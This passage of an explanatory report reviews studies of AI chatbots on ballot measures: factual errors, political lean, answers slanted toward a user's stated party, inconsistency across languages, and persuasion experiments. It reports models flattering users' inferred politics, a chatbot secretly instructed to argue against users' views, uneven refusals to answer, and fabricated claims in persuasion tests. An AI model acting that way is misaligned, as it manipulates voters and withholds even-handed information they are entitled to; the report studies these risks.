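Many of the errors came from changes in the law. Arizona, for example, used to give voters five business days after an election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but a temporary law had changed this to five calendar days. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline. A chatbot explaining a ballot measure could make the same kind of error, because the explanation has to start with current law.

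The models also omitted facts they could supply when asked directly. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 did. Someone who asks what Proposition 40 does is asking a similarly broad question, and may not know that Propositions 41 and 42 could stop it from taking effect.

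These percentages are not estimates of typical performance, because the ISD team chose states with recent legal changes or controversies and asked each question only once. The team tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the consumer apps' election safeguards. The June tests may also have been too early to show the full effect of OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with an election-data provider.

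*AI and Elections* (2026), by the US democracy organisation States United, reports the lowest error rate. In autumn 2025, the organisation found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI summaries. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses. The improvement is probably real, but smaller than it looks. Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions during the second round, so at least 79 of the 402 responses were only lists of links, which are unlikely to contain factual errors. Many of the questions were also simple, such as when a state holds its general election, while ISD asked about rules that had just changed.

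The company Forum AI got results at the other extreme when it sent 3,136 prompts about news and politics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Across all topics, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives error rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The company's headline figure, that 90% of election answers were flawed, counts partisan lean and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors.

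Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single false detail, which penalises long answers full of names and figures. AI judges graded the answers and agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time, so the percentages could contain considerable error. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude is probably too wide for grading errors to explain, and OpenAI's model also came first in ISD's test.

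Voters can't rely on citations to identify which answers to trust. Claude had the best average source quality in Forum AI's test and still made factual errors in four out of ten answers. ISD found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the most accurate models, even though 95% of GPT-5.5's citations went to government sources and only 38% of Gemini's did. A lack of citations was a bad sign, though, since only a third of uncited answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the uncited answers in Spanish were.

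No published test appears to measure how accurately general assistants describe the content of ballot measures. ISD and States United tested them on voting procedures, and Forum AI tested them on the news. The Stanford team plans to compare leading models with VoteMate, a nonprofit's ballot assistant, on accuracy and neutrality, which may fill part of this gap. Until then, any estimate of the error rate on measures is a guess. The rate could be lower than for voting procedures, because a measure has one fixed text and often an official explanation, or higher, because a measure is new and may exist for only a few months before the vote.

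### Errors peculiar to live measures

Models can perform much better when given the right documents. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models judged claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best set-up scored 0.90 with summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles and 0.27 without them. But journalists had already worked out the answers in those articles, whereas official texts answer only some of the questions about a ballot measure.

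Ballot measure numbers are reused and pages about older measures stay online, so an assistant that searches the open web can confuse a measure with an older one of the same number. Retrieving only from the current official guide prevents this. In ISD's test, even with web search on, DeepSeek gave 2024 election dates 15 times and treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses. The simplest safeguard is to restrict retrieval to the coming election and to begin each answer with the measure's year and subject, so that the voter can notice a mix-up.

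**Withdrawn and amended measures.** After the Swiss court annulled the vote on the marriage penalty, the committee withdrew its initiative. An assistant whose information ended at the ruling would have told voters to expect a second vote. Voters could not have learned of the withdrawal from the official booklet, because the government printed it before the first vote. The same problem arises when sponsors amend a draft and the old version stays online. In both cases, an assistant needs the election authority's current list of measures as well as the official text, and it should give the date of the version it describes.

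The closest evidence on how well assistants keep up with a changing ballot is about candidates rather than ballot measures. States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor in three states, and 89% of its lists left out declared candidates. ChatGPT did worst in Arizona, where candidates were still entering the race.

A trial judge ordered a new label for California's Proposition 5 of 2024, but an appeals court soon reversed the order. An assistant relying on a news story about the order would have given voters a label that never appeared on the ballot. Retrieving the final label avoids this error, but that label still left out the two-thirds rule. Some voters may also know a measure by an earlier name. Someone who signed the petition for "Limit on Marriage" might not have recognised Proposition 8 under its new title, so an assistant should mention both titles.

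A chatbot can reverse what a "yes" vote does. In Maine's 2020 vote on vaccination exemptions, for example, a "no" vote kept the new law. Retrieval helps because the ballot explained what each vote would do, but it may not be enough if the voter's question already contains the mistake, as in "I want to keep the vaccine law, so I vote yes, right?"

Chatbots handle such questions poorly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 2,100 questions about that day's BBC reporting. The best got more than 90% right in multiple-choice form, but their accuracy fell 11 to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. Accuracy also fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong (Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*). An assistant can reduce the risk by describing each outcome before the vote that leads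 to it. For example, it could say that the exemptions return if "yes" wins and stay abolished if "no" wins. A voter who had the two reversed would then notice immediately.

A local measure, such as a city's parking tax, may have an official text, two campaign websites and no press coverage. If the city has published the text in a form that software can read, the assistant can retrieve a reliable source. Otherwise it may have to rely on a campaign's website, or it may find a measure with the same letter in another city. The ISD team warn that their results may not extend to less visible civic matters. They also note that earlier ISD research showed how hostile actors can influence chatbots on topics with few authoritative sources. A campaign could likewise influence a chatbot's answers about a local measure by publishing more pages than anyone else.

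When the documents don't contain the answer, an assistant should say that it doesn't know, as BallotBot did in 11% of its responses. It should also say who might know, but assistants often fail to do this. In States United's tests, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place but in only 34% of its other answers.

Official sources also do not guarantee consistent answers. When CalMatters journalists tested the California fire agency's public chatbot, it gave different answers to slightly reworded versions of the same question, according to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). Two voters who word a question about the same measure differently could therefore get different explanations from the same official text.

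Retrieval can also be too narrow. Ash and colleagues built a separate version of BallotBot for each proposition. In 2024 this did little harm, because the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties have little to do with one another. A 2026 chatbot with the same design would have answered questions about Proposition 40 without access to the pages on Propositions 41 and 42.

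## Do models lean one way on real ballot measures?

Researchers usually find that language models answer political questionnaires left of centre. There is much less evidence on real ballot measures, and it looks different. When Barmettler had leading models vote on 48 Swiss measures, most agreed more with centre parties than with the left, and two voted "no" on nearly all of them. Other studies show that a model's answers also change with the language and wording of the question and the apparent politics of the person asking.

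### What political questionnaires measure

Many of these tests use a voting advice application, a questionnaire that matches a voter's views to parties. In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera gave Germany's Wahl-O-Mat to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The larger models, such as Llama3-70B, gave answers closest to the positions of left-leaning parties. Smaller ones often stayed neutral, especially in English.

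Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that six newer models leaned left on three questionnaires. The largest had 1,540 questions from Pew surveys that Democrats and Republicans had answered. Each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57 to 63% of these questions, and on 75 to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

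They then repeated the 500 most partisan questions with an added sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that questionnaires partly measure a model's sycophancy towards whoever it thinks is asking. When they asked models to describe the person behind a plain survey question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models picked the one Democrats prefer. This is suggestive, but a model's account of what a questioner wants may have little to do with what produces its answer, as the researchers acknowledge. The models also leaned left when questioners didn't mention their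 own politics, and many voters will ask that way.

A model may recognise a multiple-choice or other closed question as a test and answer it differently, according to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which instead uses open-ended requests modelled on real chat logs. A model's lean can also change with the task. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Gemini recommended parties to 6,022 respondents of a German election survey, based on their policy preferences and priorities. It chose the far-right AfD much more often than the study's "Expert model" did, and hardly ever chose the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. The study covers parties rather than ballot measures, but it suggests that a questionnaire score may not predict what a model will tell voters.

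### From a questionnaire to 48 Swiss votes

Barmettler directly compared a questionnaire with real measures. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and had 75 questions, such as whether the country should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler gave it to 72 models, kept the 66 that answered enough of it, and compared them with 184 elected members of the lower house of parliament.

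Nine leading models voted on 48 national measures from March 2021 to March 2026, using the government's booklets. Each model saw each measure in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three levels of detail: a short summary, the summary plus factual background, and the full text with both sides' arguments. The models could answer only "yes" or "no". The main results come from the German summaries and cover eight models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of those summaries.

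Smartvote has four possible answers, which count as 100 (yes), 75 (rather yes), 25 (rather no) and 0 (no). Barmettler scored a model's agreement with a party like this:

Agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² ÷ 100²)

Suppose a model answers three questions with 100, 75 and 0, and a party's answers are 100, 25 and 25. The differences are 0, 50 and 25. Their squares are 0, 2,500 and 625, which average about 1,042. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.104, so the agreement is 89.6 out of 100.

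For the 48 measures, agreement was the percentage on which the model's answer matched the party's official recommendation. If the model and the party in the example had to answer "yes" or "no" to the same three questions, they would match on two, or 67%. Part of any drop in agreement between the two tests therefore comes from the scoring, so the result that matters is which parties a model agrees with most.

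On Smartvote, models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Chinese and Western models, both open and closed, were all in the same narrow centre-left area. The agreement formula favours parties that give moderate answers, so it would tend to understate a left lean rather than create one.

The models' average agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the ballot measures than on Smartvote. Agreement with the Greens was 33 points lower, but agreement with the centre-right Liberals was only 6 points lower. Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party on the measures, though they had agreed most with the Social Democrats or the Greens on Smartvote. Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals, another centrist party, on both tests.

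Barmettler summarised this with a rank correlation between a party's place from left to right and the model's agreement with it. A value of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means it rises. The average was −0.77 on the Smartvote questionnaire and +0.34 on the measures, and all eight models had a higher value on the measures. But each correlation rests on only six parties, and none of the eight on the measures was individually statistically significant. The evidence that the models leaned left less on the measures than on Smartvote is much stronger than the evidence for any exact position. A model's place on Smartvote also did not predict which side it favoured on the measures.

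### Why the lean might fade

Barmettler favors the explanation that Smartvote asks about principles, while a ballot measure is a specific bill with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that supports change less often when given the costs would agree with them less on ballot measures without becoming more right-wing.

Two things count against this. Only two models voted "no" much more than half the time, while the other six voted "yes" on 45 to 65% of the measures. The models were also more centrist on the German summaries, which contained no arguments from either side, than on the Smartvote questions, which did contain arguments. Adding the arguments made little difference, and each model gave the same answer at all three levels of detail on 81 to 96% of measures.

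A simpler explanation is that the two tests cover different proposals. A model could favour a higher minimum wage and oppose a particular pension bill without treating principles and bills differently. Ruling this out would require testing the same models on the same proposals, presented both as principles and as bills.

The models' answers may also reflect results in their training data, since most of the votes took place before the companies trained them. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome on 47 of the 48 measures, including 12 of the 13 close votes, in which the winning side got 55% or less. Few people, if any, could predict close votes that accurately from a one-paragraph summary, so at least some of GPT-5.4's answers probably reflect outcomes in its training data.

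Barmettler checked for this by comparing votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant difference. But the check is weak because it included only eight post-release votes each for Cohere's Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, so it could miss even a large real drop. Command A's match rate fell from 80% to 75% after release, and Llama's fell from 75% to 62.5%.

Barmettler also argues that memory could not explain the shift towards the centre, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. This seems wrong, since centre parties are usually on the winning side of Swiss votes and a model that repeated the results would agree with them most. However, memory is a poor explanation for Grok 4.20, which also moved away from the left but matched only 60% of outcomes.

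*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with real proposals, did find a lean. It had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. The models came out centre-left in all three countries and agreed little with right-wing conservative parties, so a concrete proposal doesn't remove the lean by itself. However, the models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and saw only the clauses that demanded action, without any background. Those clauses may have more in common with a questionnaire than with a voter booklet.

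Barmettler's study is the most direct evidence on how models treat ballot measures, but it is limited. It has one author and covers eight usable models and one country. It used a single set of instructions and ran the models through developer interfaces rather than the apps that voters use. Its main limitation is that it forced models to cast a one-word vote, which few voters ask for and assistants seldom volunteer. A model could vote like a centrist but explain measures in a way that favours one side, or vote with one side but explain measures evenly.

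### Two models that nearly always voted "no"

Grok voted "no" on 45 of the 48 measures (94%) and Mistral Large on 40 (83%), while the other models did not differ significantly from an even split. The measures' politics do not explain this. Barmettler classed 23 measures as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive measures and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%.

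A test that measured only left-right bias would have rated both models as balanced and missed their lean towards "no". That lean helps whoever prefers the current law, which may be landlords on one measure and tenants on the next. It also adds to the advantage the "no" side already has. Eight of the 48 Swiss votes were decided by less than 3 percentage points, so even a modest push towards "no" on every measure could sometimes decide the result.

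A model can match many of the voters' decisions and still lean one way. Barmettler's figures imply that Swiss voters approved 22 of the 48 measures, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched 54% of the results. Grok matched 60%, only slightly more.

Caution could be a reasonable response to a short summary of a law, and Grok's votes show some sign of it. Its "yes" rate rose from 6% to 25% when it was given the full text. But that comparison covers only the 36 measures on which it gave an answer, and a 75% "no" rate is still far from even. Caution also doesn't explain Mistral's results. Mistral voted "yes" on 17% of the measures in German but on 82% of those it answered in Romansh.

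Perhaps these models tend to answer "no" whatever the question. The Swiss votes can't show whether they do, because a "no" there nearly always keeps the current law, so a habit of saying "no" would look like a preference for the status quo. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried to separate the two by rewording questions about legal texts. Braun asked five models, for example, whether a contract clause was valid or void, whether they agreed that it was valid, and whether they disagreed. Braun concluded that the models leaned towards "no" in English, whatever it meant, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

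Braun's counts look more like a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes, which on a ballot would favour the status quo. When asked in English whether they disagreed with a statement, all five models answered "yes" more often than "no". With both the "agree" and "disagree" wordings, they rejected the statement more often than when they simply chose between two options. The order of the options may explain some of this, and the models were classifying contract clauses, which is very different from judging a policy.

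*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines how models respond to moral dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that models endorsed inaction more often than people did. All except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change their decision about the same action.

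Measures on which "no" brings change, such as a Maine people's veto or California's Proposition 3, would show which tendency has more effect on a model's answers to ballot questions. A model biased against change should lean towards "yes" on these measures.

### The same measure in another language

Barmettler used official translations of the same booklets in four languages, so a model with a settled position should have voted the same way in each. The table shows how often each model voted "yes" when it saw only the summary, and the share of measures on which its answers agreed across languages.

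| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
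| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

A model can have similar "yes" rates in different languages but still answer individual measures differently. Command A voted "yes" on half the measures in both German and French, but it gave the same answer in all four languages on only 77% of measures. Grok's 83% is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because a model that answers "no" almost every time will usually give matching answers. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score could reflect stable judgement or recall of the same result in every language.

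Refusal rates were just as uneven. Gemini refused 98% of the short German summaries and 54% of the short Romansh ones, but only 13% of the full German texts. Grok, by contrast, rarely refused a short summary but refused 50 to 73% of the longer French texts. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh summaries, so its 82% "yes" rate there is based on about 28 answers. Counting every refusal as a "no" would lower that rate to about 48%.

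Refusing to cast a vote is not necessarily a fault. Barmettler also counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals, and some of those may have been sensible explanations of both sides. But a Swiss citizen's chance of getting an answer depended on the language and length of the text, and that is hard to defend. No company would choose this deliberately, which suggests that nobody had tested for it.

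The language a model writes in also affects longer texts. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, which produced about 74,000 passages. On each topic and in each language, every model argued for one side, argued for the other, and wrote neutrally. Software then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. A neutral passage about immigration might fall halfway in one language and closer to one side in another.

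The language of the request accounted for 62% of the consistent differences in where the neutral passages fell, and the choice of model accounted for 12%. No language shifted the passages in the same direction on every topic, so one correction per language would not fix the problem. The pattern was similar in all 11 models, so switching to another assistant would help little.

But consistent differences between models, languages and topics made up only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% came from differences between requests within the same model, language and topic, mainly in wording. The software's placements also matched human judgements only loosely. And because every model received the same translated phrases, the translations may have caused some of the "language" effect.

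Barmettler's finding that GPT-5.4 and Claude voted almost identically in all four languages doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured different things. A model can cast the same vote in French and German but stress different points when it explains the measure, and most voters ask for an explanation rather than a vote.

In a separate check, Amayuelas and colleagues used an AI judge to compare pairs of requests for opposite sides. The judge graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. The worst results were on gender, immigration and climate change, where all 11 models leaned the same way. Measures on these subjects probably deserve the closest testing.

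### The same question from another voter

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers from MIT and Stanford put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November. They collected over 16 million responses, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025). *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers wrote 573 questions and combined them with 22 variations, such as opening with "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican".

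Every model analysed changed its answers in response to such openings. Asked about the health care debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told a Democrat that Democrats wanted wider access and affordability while Republicans favoured market-based solutions. For a Republican, it began with Republican priorities, which it described as less government involvement, lower costs and more choice. Both descriptions are fair, but each voter got the more flattering account of their own party. The researchers mostly measured how much the answers differed, which does not show whether they became more slanted. Companies have since replaced these models.

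Several Claude and GPT models also began to answer some kinds of question slightly differently on 3 September 2024, and Cen and colleagues could not trace the change to any known update. An assistant tested in the summer may therefore answer voters differently in November.

MIT researchers ran a successor, the LLM Election Observatory, during the 2026 midterms. Every few days, they asked several chatbots a fixed set of questions, varying the user's location, party and identity (Abazorius, *Q&A*, 2026). In September, the researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias, but Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, warned voters not to treat AI as neutral (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

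Few people state their party before asking a question, but an assistant may infer it from earlier conversations. The best evidence on this comes from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study that covered Senate races and other election topics but not ballot measures. In the last days before the midterms, 160 Americans sent the same questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated the slant of each answer without being told whether memory was on.

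With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The average can hide large individual shifts, such as that of a Michigan Democrat whose answer was rated neutral with memory off but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. The results are preliminary.

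Users sometimes want answers adapted to their views. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, created 36,300 fictional voters for Japan's 2026 election and asked five models to advise them. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by at most 7. It is appropriate for advice to follow a voter's stated views, even if it is surprising that all five models recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters. There is no such reason to vary an explanation of what a measure does, because the measure's text is the same for everyone.

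A voter's wording can also tilt the answer, even when it reveals nothing about the voter. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, for example using "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. Building one side's assumptions into the question moved answers further, by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for vocabulary.

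The wording of a question is especially likely to affect an assistant's answer when the question is about a ballot measure, because campaigns work hard to give measures favourable names. In 2008, one voter might have asked about California's Proposition 8 by its petition title and another by its ballot title. To give both the same explanation, an assistant would have to identify the measure and work from its text.

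## How far can a conversation move a vote, and when is that manipulation?

A chatbot that argues for one side of a ballot measure can shift people's support considerably in a few minutes. The effect on the election result would be far smaller, because few voters have such a conversation and much of the change fades. Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, so it is often hard to distinguish informing voters from manipulating them.

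### The Massachusetts experiment

In 2024, Massachusetts voters voted on Question 4, an initiative to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 501 residents of the state talk to a chatbot. Participants first rated their position on the measure from 0 ("strongly no") to 100 ("strongly yes") and explained it in their own words. The researchers gave this explanation to the chatbots that argued about Question 4 and instructed them to tailor their arguments to it.

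Strong opponents talked to either a chatbot that argued for "yes" or a control chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong supporters talked to either a chatbot that argued for "no" or the control. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that argued for "yes" or one that argued for "no".

| Starting position | Comparison | People | Difference in support afterwards | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
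| Below 20 | "Yes" chatbot against control | 99 | +14.8 points | ±8.8 |
| 20 to 80 | "Yes" chatbot against "no" chatbot | 193 | +22.7 points | ±5.7 |
| Above 80 | "No" chatbot against control | 209 | −5.6 points | ±3.3 |

The figure of 22.7 combines the pull of two opposing chatbots. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points.

Opponents moved more than supporters, which is surprising if, as Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz found, "no" is the easier side to argue. But the gap is about 9 points, and its margin of error is the same size. The supporters may also have held firmer views to begin with.

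The conversations also affected opinions beyond Question 4. In the middle group, people who had heard the case for "yes" were 8.9 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general than people who had heard the case for "no". Views on cannabis did not clearly change.

Lin and colleagues report no follow-up on Question 4, so nobody knows how long these effects lasted. In a similar experiment they ran on the 2024 presidential race, 84% of participants returned for a follow-up more than a month later. About a third of each person's initial change remained. A direct comparison of those who had heard the case for Harris with those who had heard the case for Trump gave a lower figure, about a quarter, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

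The fading of a conversation's persuasive effect offers little protection to someone who consults an assistant while filling out a ballot, though it matters more when the conversation takes place weeks before the vote.

### Why measures may be easier to move

In the presidential experiment, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured Harris or Trump. Afterwards the two groups differed by only 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The closest equivalent for Question 4 is the 22.7-point gap, but that figure excludes people with strong views, whom the presidential figure includes. Even 2.9 points is large by campaign standards. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate for political advertising of less than one percentage point of the vote.

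Question 4 divided people less along party lines than the presidential race did, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* suggests that chatbots may be especially persuasive where voters' identities are less entrenched. Chatbots may also be persuasive on ballot measures because many voters know so little about them that a handful of new facts can outweigh everything they knew before.

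The difference may depend more on how settled people's opinions are than on whether they are voting on a measure or a candidate. When Lin and colleagues repeated the candidate experiment in Canada and Poland in 2025, the gap between the two sides was about 10 points in each country. By 2024 most Americans had made up their minds about Trump. A measure on abortion or same-sex marriage might be almost as hard to shift as a presidential race, while an obscure bond measure might be easier to shift than Question 4.

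The two American experiments also used different instructions. The presidential chatbots were told to be subtle, respectful and fact-based, and to influence both whom people preferred and whether they voted. The Question 4 chatbots were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Everyone in these studies had agreed to chat with an AI, and a referee warned in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that such people may be more open to new arguments than voters at large.

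### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with models instructed to change their minds. Each model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than 1 point.

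A March 2025 version of GPT-4o also made more errors when it used more facts. Under the facts-and-evidence strategy, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies, presumably because it ran short of good ones.

The errors do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. It is reassuring that lying did not help, but this also means that a developer could remove every false claim from a chatbot and it would keep most of its persuasiveness. The Question 4 chatbots were persuasive with claims that another AI model gave a median accuracy score of 90 out of 100.

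A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

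Whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

All these models were advocates, and an assistant explaining a measure should not be one. But the results suggest that the amount of material on each side matters as well as its accuracy. An answer with six facts in favour of a measure and two against could push a voter towards "yes" even if all eight were true. The size of this effect may also depend on which assistant the voter uses. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

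### Open and covert argument

People in these experiments had a political conversation because researchers paid them to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that to be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps in conditions closer to daily life. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever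 the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

One survey question asked about a payment of $1,500 a month. Velez and colleagues treated support for it as a "yes" vote on a hypothetical ballot proposal, and any other answer as a "no". The eight weeks of covert argument moved this vote by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

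The covert version had few openings to bring up basic income, mentioning it in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage the subject. The mentions were also brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

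Timing explains part of the contrast. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening within the previous day, the covert effect was about three times larger than average, but still under a third of the open effect.

A voter who asks about a ballot measure falls between these two cases. The voter has raised the subject, so the assistant can answer at length without waiting for an opening. But the voter expects an explanation and may not notice if it leans one way. A smaller test in the same study is closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either took a favourable view of it or weighed the pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about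 half as much as the open argument about basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Chatbots may also sway people who use them only to inform themselves. In *Large Language Models Are Often Politically Extreme*, Aldahoul and colleagues (2025) found that voters who discussed a political issue with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference.

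### From a shift in support to a result

People can move on a support scale without changing their vote. Someone who moves from 30 to 45 out of 100 will probably still vote "no", while someone who moves from 48 to 52 may switch sides. Another of the journal's referees made this point about the presidential experiment, saying that a committed supporter who drops from 100 to 98 has conceded very little.

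The support scale can also understate the change in votes. The open conversation about basic income moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points out of 100, but it moved the hypothetical vote by 21 points. Many people must have been close to changing their vote already. In Canada, a gap of 10 points on the scale went with a gap of 8 to 10 points in voting intentions. Lin and colleagues report only the support scale for Question 4, so their 22.7 points could correspond to a larger or smaller change in votes.

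The effect on a result also depends on how many voters have the conversation:

Change in the "yes" share = share of voters who consult an assistant × average net shift in their votes

If 10% of voters consult an assistant and it raises the "yes" share among them by 5 points, the overall "yes" share rises by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. A measure heading for 49.8% would pass with 50.3%. In the Swiss vote on the marriage penalty, "yes" fell about 0.84 points short of half, so the "yes" share among that 10% would have had to rise by about 8.4 points to change the majority.

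If assistants push half of their users towards "yes" and the other half equally towards "no", the net effect is zero, even though every user got a slanted answer. If the leading assistants lean the same way, their effects add up.

Current use of AI assistants for ballot measures is probably below 10%. Pew's figure of 8% counts people who use them for any midterm information, and many of those people will not have asked about a measure. In Anthropic's usage data, which Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. About one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

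Covert influence can reach a larger group, since it can affect anyone who uses the assistant for any purpose. If half of all voters used an assistant with hidden instructions and it moved their votes by 1 point on average, the result would again change by 0.5 points. This figure is speculative because 1 point is an estimate and the true effect might be zero. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects on issues where opinions are more fixed.

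### When influence becomes manipulation

A large effect does not prove manipulation, because a good argument should change some people's minds. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons. Philosophers disagree about the details. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, describes accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure.
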